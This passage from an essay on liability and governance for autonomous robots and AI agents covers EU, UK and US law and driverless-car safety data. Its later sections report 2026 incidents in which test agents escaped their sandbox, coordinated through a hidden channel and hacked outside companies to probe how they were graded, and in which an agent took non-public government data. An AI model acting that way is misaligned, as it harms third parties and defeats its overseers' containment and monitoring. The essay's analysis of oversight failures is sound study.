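- The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
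- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They decide who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it may be in most cases about neural networks.

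Only human beings can claim for their losses, although others, such as an insurer that has paid an injured person, can take over that person's claim. The passer-by can recover for her injury, including medically recognised harm to her mental health, and for a smashed phone. If the tile also dented a courier company's van, the company would have to rely on other law, because the directive excludes property used only for work. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

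The manufacturer still has one important defence, unless the member state has removed it. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance of the defect is not enough. The first company whose robot learned to stack tiles by a gutter might conceivably succeed with this defence, but it would have to explain why no test on a sloping roof could have revealed the danger.

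The directive leaves liability for the roofing firm's carelessness to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A victim may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the firm that left the pavement open.

### The British consultation

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, is considering similar changes. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the 1987 Act still achieves its purposes, particularly for emerging technology. Its *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals, on which the Commission is consulting from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, so the 1987 Act will continue to apply for some time.

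Some of the Law Commission's proposals resemble the European rules. "Product" would include software and AI systems, claimants could rely on a rebuttable presumption of defect, and online marketplaces could be liable. The Commission also wants a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect, because courts are uncertain what to consider when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. It proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products.

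The Commission's proposal on time limits could matter a great deal for robots that learn. At present a claim expires ten years after the producer supplied the product, a limit lawyers call the long-stop. The Commission would restart this period whenever a producer substantially modified the product, and would extend it to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. A major update from the manufacturer might restart the period, but it is less clear whether behaviour the robot learned on its own would, since the manufacturer made no change. The preamble to the European directive treats continuous learning as a possible source of substantial modification, and the final British rules will need to be equally clear.

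### California's barred defence

The United States has no general product liability statute, so the rules vary by state. California already had a broad negligence rule, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system autonomously caused the harm.

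*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines AI broadly. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Both the roofing robot and the program that books the firm's jobs would qualify. In California, neither the manufacturer nor the firm could defend itself simply by telling a jury that the robot acted on its own.

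Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The manufacturer could therefore argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the stacking, which is the main premise of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. The statute prevents defendants from blaming the machine, but it doesn't impose liability on anyone who took reasonable care. Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted, which seems right. Only the claim that the company could not have known was ever much of an excuse, and the prohibition mostly keeps people from confusing it with the claim that the robot acted autonomously.

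### A federal bill about agents that hack

AI agents are less certain to count as products than robots are, because an agent has no body and often reaches its users as an online service. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

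A second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns hacking. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reported in November that the bill had not yet passed.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that distinguishes those who run agents from those who develop them. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

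Suppose the roofing firm's booking agent cannot get an early delivery of tiles, so it breaks into the supplier's system and moves the firm up the queue. The developer's position depends on what it knew about the agent's abilities and what it did about them. This test is sensible because a company can study an agent's abilities before release even if it cannot predict what the agent will do with them.

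The firm's position is more puzzling. Recklessness normally means disregarding a known risk, so a court might have to decide whether software can do this. Hawley avoids the problem in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under such a rule, a court would consider the firm's state of mind, for example by asking whether it gave the agent unnecessary passwords.

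### Amazon against Perplexity

American judges have also begun to decide whose act it is when an agent does something. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from the store while the case continued.

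On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. When the user types a request, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the browser, running on the user's own computer, exchanges data with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help.

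The court also rejected the idea that the assistant itself might be the one gaining access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authority, and that word covers individuals and companies but not programs.

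The ruling is much narrower than Bryson's view that every machine is a tool, although it sounds like an endorsement of it. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including for injuries. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's reading of the law, also accepts that Amazon may have other viable claims.

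Calling the assistant a tool also leaves open who was using it. The shopper chose the goal, while Perplexity's servers worked out each step. If the roofing robot sent pictures to its manufacturer's computers and received instructions on where to put each tile, few people would say that the firm alone had stacked the tiles. The judges had reason for caution, since a hacking law with criminal penalties could apply to ordinary shoppers. But their answer still treats the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what would happen to users if Amazon pursued them instead. He also expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the actor beyond a point that nobody has yet defined.

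In September the appeals court refused another request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

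### Attribution, dogs and electronic persons

All of these laws and rulings hold a person or company responsible for the machine. The simplest general model does the same by attributing a machine's actions to whoever uses it, without making the machine a legal person. Contract law already works this way. In nearly every American state, two programs can form a binding contract for their owners even if no human looked at it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

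Injury claims also need a standard for judging whether the robot did anything wrong. A group of experts who advised the European Commission on liability in 2019 proposed that a firm using a machine to do an employee's work should pay for the machine's failures as it would for an employee's. Courts would compare the machine with a competent human worker and, once machines outperform people, with other machines of the same kind. A competent roofer doesn't stack tiles above an open pavement, so the firm would have to compensate the passer-by. The robot's failure would take the place of an employee's carelessness in the passer-by's case, without anyone having to pretend that the robot had a duty.

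Enrique Schaerer and two colleagues proposed in 2009 that the law treat robots like domestic animals, since both act without direction and belong to somebody. In California, a dog's owner is liable for a bite in a public place even if the dog had never bitten anyone. Under the older common law, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous, which people sometimes describe as allowing it one free bite. The older rule suits robots poorly. Each dog has its own habits, but a manufacturer may sell a thousand robots with the same dangerous habit, such as stacking tiles by the gutter, and each robot's first accident could escape strict liability.

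The Californian version is better because it would make the firm pay for the first tile and so give it a reason to keep the robot under control. But dog law places nearly all the liability on the owner, and a breeder rarely pays for a bite. The robot's manufacturer, unlike a breeder, decided how it would learn and may still be able to change it overnight. The rule therefore works only if the firm can recover its money from the manufacturer when the design was at fault.

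The most controversial model makes the machine itself liable. This would require treating it as a legal person, meaning something that can have legal rights and duties. A legal person need not be a person in the moral sense. A company, for example, is a legal person even though it has no feelings. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

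More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea the following year. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal personality suited them. Corporate personality, for example, relies on human beings who act for the company. Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had warned in 2017 that people could use such robots to shield themselves from liability. If the manufacturer gives each robot £50,000, the passer-by's injuries cost £400,000 and she can sue only the robot, she loses £350,000 and the manufacturer has limited its own loss to £50,000. If the robot has enough insurance to pay her in full, its legal personality doesn't help her, because the manufacturer could have taken out the policy in its own name. In 2020 the Parliament itself proposed that any reform start by making clear that AI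 systems have no legal personality.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. They think a society could grant parts of the bundle separately. It might let people make contracts with an AI system and impose sanctions on it without deciding whether the system is conscious. Maritime law has a precedent, since a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a debt even if the owner is out of reach.

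This proposal is better than the one from 2017 because it starts with a problem and bases the choice of legal powers on what would solve it. It makes most sense for an AI agent that runs on rented computers, has money in an account and has no traceable owner. The sanction would have to reach the money or the computers because, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, a penalty need not deter software. The roofing robot doesn't raise this problem, because its owner can be identified from the name on the van.

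### What professional codes add

Courts usually get involved after somebody has been hurt, but engineers' codes impose duties earlier, and on individuals as well as companies. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Suppose she sets a limit to keep the robot from placing tiles near the edge of a roof, and her manager removes the limit because it slows the robot down. She must object that day, even if no tile ever falls. The code covers this case without a special rule about autonomy.

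Under the ACM's current code, from 2018, computing professionals should take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or it should not be deployed. This is stricter than most liability law. A manufacturer that tested a robot with such a system once, sold it and never reassessed it would have broken the code even if the robot turned out to be harmless.

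IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes a process for designing any system, autonomous or not. The design team finds out whom the system will affect and what they value, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that it can trace to the finished product. Done properly, this process would have led the manufacturer to identify the people on the pavement as affected before anyone wrote code. But following the process does not guarantee a good result, since a team can record a value and still rank it too low.

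The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, gives robot designers guidance on assessing ethical hazards as well as physical ones. The ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy, people's over-reliance on a machine, and a self-learning system exceeding its remit. The standard also adopts the principle that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

The NSPE code and IEEE 7000 cover autonomy with general duties and methods, while the ACM code and BS 8611 list learning as an additional source of risk. None of them transfers an engineer's duty to the machine. Enforcement is weak. The ACM can expel a member, but many programmers have never joined, and the two standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires them. In court, however, a lawyer may use a published standard to show what a careful manufacturer would have done.

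### Who pays and who is to blame

Even a finding of negligence does not quite amount to blame. In an English case of 1837, a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly, to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent man. That standard is reasonable for deciding who should pay for the cottages, but a person who did his honest best may owe money without deserving much resentment. Strict liability is even further from blame, since the manufacturer of the hammer must pay even if it took great care.

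Contracts separate liability from blame more sharply. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the roofing firm accepts such terms, it may have to bear a loss that began with the provider's poor testing. The provider is still just as much to blame, and the passer-by can still sue it because she signed nothing. Under the European directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to her by contract.

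Insurance spreads the cost among people who had no part in the accident. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a panel discussion in Washington considered compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm by AI, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. They were more cautious about criminal law, which comes closest to blame because it usually requires a particular state of mind. They warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

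A settlement can also leave open who was to blame. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, but it was investigators who established what the company's engineers and managers had done. A passer-by who wants to know why a tile hit her may learn more from the evidence the manufacturer has to disclose than from the payment she receives.

Keeping compensation separate from blame has an advantage. If the injured woman could recover her costs only by proving that somebody was careless, her lawyers would have a strong reason to make the foreman look careless, because he was standing nearest. When the manufacturer has to pay for a defect regardless of fault, she can be compensated without anyone falsely accusing him.

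## Deploying autonomous systems before the rules for them exist

Most of the law that applies to the roofing robot was written before the robot existed. A firm that wants to use one may find no rule about how to test it, how often to inspect what it has learned, or whom to tell when it behaves strangely. The firm could wait for those rules, use the robot cautiously and learn from what happens, or carry on under the general duties it already has.

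### New abilities without rules or concepts

In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) wrote that computers let people do things they could not do before, and that policies for what they should do are often missing or inadequate. He called this a policy vacuum. It can affect an individual deciding how to behave or a society deciding what to allow.

Moor thinks that applying an ethical theory to the new case usually fails, because a conceptual vacuum tends to accompany the policy vacuum. One of his examples is computer programs. Before we can decide whether anyone may own a program, we need to know whether it is more like an idea, which nobody owns; a text, which its author can copyright; or a process, which its inventor can patent.

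The roofing robot raises both problems. If nobody has decided how often a foreman should inspect its habits, a regulator can set an interval. It is harder to decide whether a habit the robot learned on a customer's roof is part of the product the manufacturer sold. The judges in the Perplexity case faced a similar difficulty when they had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers while an assistant did the shopping.

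However, a policy vacuum is rarely complete. Even if no rule mentions roofing robots, existing rules may still apply to them. Someone who invents a new way of throwing tiles off a roof doesn't need a new policy to know that he should first check for people below.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist David Collingridge explained in 1980 why it is difficult to write rules for a technology early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He adds, in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

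His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause. A British royal commission at the time thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time cities had smog, people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why late control is so hard. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it. After five years of cheap robots, roofing firms may have sold their scaffolding and promised householders lower prices. They would then fight a rule that closed the pavement during every job, a rule they would hardly have noticed in the first year.

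*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the Collingridge dilemma is not really a dilemma. There is certainly a middle ground, because knowledge of a technology grows gradually and control over it declines gradually. A manufacturer with twenty robots on twenty roofs knows more than it did in the laboratory and can still recall all of them in an afternoon. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

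### The case for waiting

A drug company has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, because the company wants to impose the risk. The case for requiring the same of a robot manufacturer is in one way stronger. A patient chooses to take a pill and hopes to benefit from it, but someone walking under the roof hasn't chosen the risk and doesn't benefit from the work. If Collingridge is right, changes are also easiest to insist on before the first sale. While it waits, the manufacturer can test its robot on empty buildings.

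Whoever writes the rules needs to know what goes wrong, and some problems appear only in use. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, since they rely on trials in human beings. Waiting also harms people. For example, a robot that kept roofers on the ground might save some of them from falls while regulators were still drafting the rules.

### The case for relying on existing rules

Negligence depends on whether people took reasonable care, whatever machine they were using, so judges have applied it to railways, lifts and power tools without waiting for a statute on each. Bryson thinks existing law should be adequate for robots too. On this view, when a company complains of a legal vacuum, it usually means that no law mentions its product by name yet.

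General duties also continue to apply as the technology changes. If legislators had written detailed rules for self-driving cars in 2010, they might have required a person in the driver's seat without considering whether that person could stay alert. A manufacturer that follows a detailed rule exactly can still breach a duty of care by being careless.

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into another company's computers, an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind it. People who want to rely on existing rules worry that calling the technology unprecedented encourages this shift.

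Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, and an engineer can't learn much from the standard of "reasonable care" if nobody has used a similar machine before. A duty of care also does not by itself require a company to report a near miss to competitors whose robots might do the same thing.

### Treating deployment as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that regulators cannot reliably anticipate how a new technology will change society, so they should treat its introduction as a social experiment and ask whether the experiment is acceptable. He adapts four principles from the ethics of research on human subjects: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies his framework to AI at work, lists responsibility as a fifth principle.

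From these principles van de Poel derives a longer list of conditions, five of which matter most for the cases here:

- *Containment.* The people running the experiment limit how far harm can spread, and increase the scale only as they learn.
- *Reversibility.* They can stop or change the experiment, and can undo the harm or at least compensate for it.
- *Monitoring.* They collect evidence about what is happening while there is still time to act on it.
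- *Consent.* They inform the people affected, who have some say in the experiment and can withdraw. Where individual consent is impractical, a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment.
- *Fair distribution.* The same people do not bear all the risk while others take the benefit, and vulnerable people receive extra protection.

This approach is useful because it gives people a way to reduce their ignorance instead of just waiting. It also distinguishes an experiment from selling a product and hoping for the best. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, says that the aim of an experiment is always to learn, and that the word suggests somebody can stop it. A manufacturer that sells 5,000 robots and never checks what happened to them exposes people to risk without running an experiment.

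The comparison with laboratory science is imperfect. According to *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a set of papers on the subject, Peter Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual meaning when the experiment involves a whole society. A chemist can change one thing and hold the rest constant, but in a city the traffic, the weather and the car's software all change in the same month, so nobody can be sure why crashes fell. Viola Schiaffonati replies, in effect, that there is another kind of control, in which the machine is corrected after its release instead of everything being anticipated beforehand. This requires the company to notice what needs correcting.

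### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Driverless cars show why a regulator can't simply demand proof of safety before deployment. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, we would want a death-free run to be so long that it had only a 5% chance of happening by luck. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

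n = −ln(0.05) / r

American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The same calculation gave the roofing robot's manufacturer 30,000 test jobs. The number for cars is much larger because road deaths are much rarer per mile than dropped tiles are per job.

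That is the most favourable case. If one person dies during the test, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to show the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. A major software update might also mean starting again, because the earlier miles would have tested different software.

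Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same formula requires fewer miles to assess them. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a company needs fewer than four million injury-free miles. A company with a small fleet can therefore learn something about its injury rate long before it can learn anything about its death rate.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

A year later, Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled hundreds of scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over the long term, waiting did not save a significant number of lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

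Small safety improvements add up because so many people die on the roads. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, about 400 fewer people die each year. The largest totals of lives saved depend on people being willing to ride in cars that drive only slightly better than they do, and on those cars continuing to improve. As Kalra and Groves recognised, one terrible crash could change people's willingness to ride.

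The two RAND studies also fit together awkwardly. The recommended policy is to release cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, but if it takes 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, it takes even more to demonstrate 10%. A regulator could therefore adopt the policy only by trusting weaker evidence, such as simulations and injury rates, and might approve some cars that are worse than human drivers. Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near-perfection, but it does little to justify releasing cars without good evidence of their safety.

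### What Waymo's crashes show

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which don't depend on police reports, and also found large reductions. Waymo has published similar figures for the 127 million miles its cars had driven by September 2025.

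There are several serious criticisms of the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's own staff made it. They had to adjust the human crash figures upwards because people don't report every crash, and adjusting too far would make the cars look safer than they are. The human average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. Most of the driving was on ordinary streets in places with little snow.

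Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has also stressed that 127 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. Cars as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without killing anyone. It also isn't obvious which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died.

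An average can also hide a particular fault. During the 2025–26 school year, officials in Austin reported about twenty cases of Waymo's cars passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. These incidents had not shown up as a rise in injuries, but a parent would reasonably want to know about them.

These criticisms limit what we can conclude, but an error in counting minor crashes would have to be enormous to turn an 85% reduction in serious crashes into an increase. The evidence supports letting Waymo continue where it already drives. It gives weaker support for sending the same cars onto icy motorways, and it doesn't cover other companies' cars.

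### The conditions applied to cars and agents

An AI agent is harder to treat as an experiment than a car is, mainly because a car has to be somewhere.

| Condition | Driverless cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The company can keep its cars to streets it has mapped | The boundary is made of software, and a capable agent may find a way through it |
| Reversibility | The company or a regulator can take the fleet off the road, though nobody can undo a death | The developer can stop a run, but cannot take back copied data or a model that others have downloaded |
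| Monitoring | Crashes are visible, and other people report them | Agents leave long records, which are useless unless somebody reads them in time |
| Consent | Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians do not choose to be near the car | Customers choose to use the agent, but the owners of other computers do not |
| Fair distribution | People on the pavement share the risk, and also the benefit if crashes fall | The developer learns from a test, and outsiders may have to clean up after it |

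Driverless cars do reasonably well on reversibility. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about twenty feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Regulators objected both to the car's behavior and to Cruise's omission of the dragging from its early accounts. Even with excellent sensors, an experiment is poorly monitored if the company withholds the worst result.

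The case for testing autonomous cars on public roads is weakest on consent. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, had not agreed to take part in the test. A city can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so the best substitute is a public decision by officials whom voters can remove, with notice to residents. Fairness then depends partly on which neighbourhoods get the cars while they are still in development.

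The events of summer 2026 showed how AI agents do on the same conditions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment on software with a known weakness. Instead, some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release.

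METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

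The agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face. Many had tasks that the test's writers had not realised were impossible, and looked for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic marking worked. The agents believed it would check whether they had solved the task honestly, but OpenAI's version did not, so breaking into another company's computers served no purpose.

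They ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

Some agents recognised that this was wrong. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another noted that the task did not permit harm to real systems, paused, and then went ahead when a different agent told it to. An agent that makes the right moral judgement may still fail to act on it, which is a good reason to keep the barrier as well.

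OpenAI had not foreseen that agents working on separate tasks would pool their efforts on such a scale, and the attack relied partly on previously unknown software flaws. But the company had already seen much of the pattern. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, a security team dealt with a related incident and let testing resume, although OpenAI says the people leading the response did not know what the earlier team had seen.

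So someone there knew, but the knowledge had not reached anyone who was both able and expected to stop the test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. The same thing would happen if one foreman saw the robot stacking tiles by the gutter on Monday and a different foreman was on duty on Wednesday.

OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it was running in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models this capable use tools in training or tests. It has also isolated its test environments more tightly, and it rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30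 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm.

These changes are sensible, but most of what we know about why OpenAI responded as it did comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint report, says that the investigators were not asked to assess the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR has since asked for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and might take weeks or months.

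The incident is strong evidence against assuming that a test is contained because it takes place in a laboratory. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. If that is right, testing a very capable agent is already a small deployment, and the developer owes outsiders some of the protection it would owe them after a release. This also weakens the advice to wait and test in private, because the agent may escape during the test.

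### Eighty-three days

While looking through old records after the July attack, OpenAI found other incidents. In one, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and obtained data and files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

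| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics site |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security problems |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline |
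| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. For most of that time it did not know, which is a failure of monitoring, but for the last 29 days it did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That might justify a few days' delay, but not leaving a government website open to the next intruder for a month, when a short message such as "we think our agent got in here" would have let the agency start looking. The government then took nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute, so not all of the delay was OpenAI's.

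Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026) and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic took the same position. Both companies acknowledged that notifying anyone is currently voluntary (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

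The Australian government has promised to make reporting compulsory in legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the offence would apply to a company if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

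### Developers who want to slow down

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its report in late August. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

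The argument for slowing down applies Collingridge's dilemma directly. If agents improve faster than anyone can study them, no one will understand them well enough while they are still easy to control. One company can't do much about this alone, because customers and investors may move to a competitor that doesn't slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His worry about losing ground to other countries is serious, since a pause by the most careful developers could leave the least careful in front. There are also reasons to be suspicious of the proposal to slow down together. Market leaders gain if everybody agrees to stay in roughly the same order, and competition authorities normally prevent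 competitors from agreeing to hold back new products.

Zuckerberg's example is useful to both sides. It shows that a company can delay a dangerous product without an agreement, which leaves other companies with less of an excuse. But when one company delays for its own reasons, the public doesn't learn what it found or when it will consider the problem solved. Slowing down is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to find out what the agents do and publishes enough for others to check.

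### Missing rules or unmet duties?

Critics quoted by GovTech blamed the Hugging Face attack on poor security, not on a machine with a will of its own. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, said even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. Others pointed out that the attack would have been a crime if a human had carried it out.

They are largely right about the safeguards. Nobody needed a new law to know that a company testing tools for breaking into computers should keep them away from other people's computers, and find out why agents keep reaching the internet when they aren't supposed to. OpenAI itself says that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. It set up the test, could have stopped it, and owned a monitoring system that would have helped. A detailed statute on AI agents might have made the company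 more careful, but it could have taken these precautions without one.

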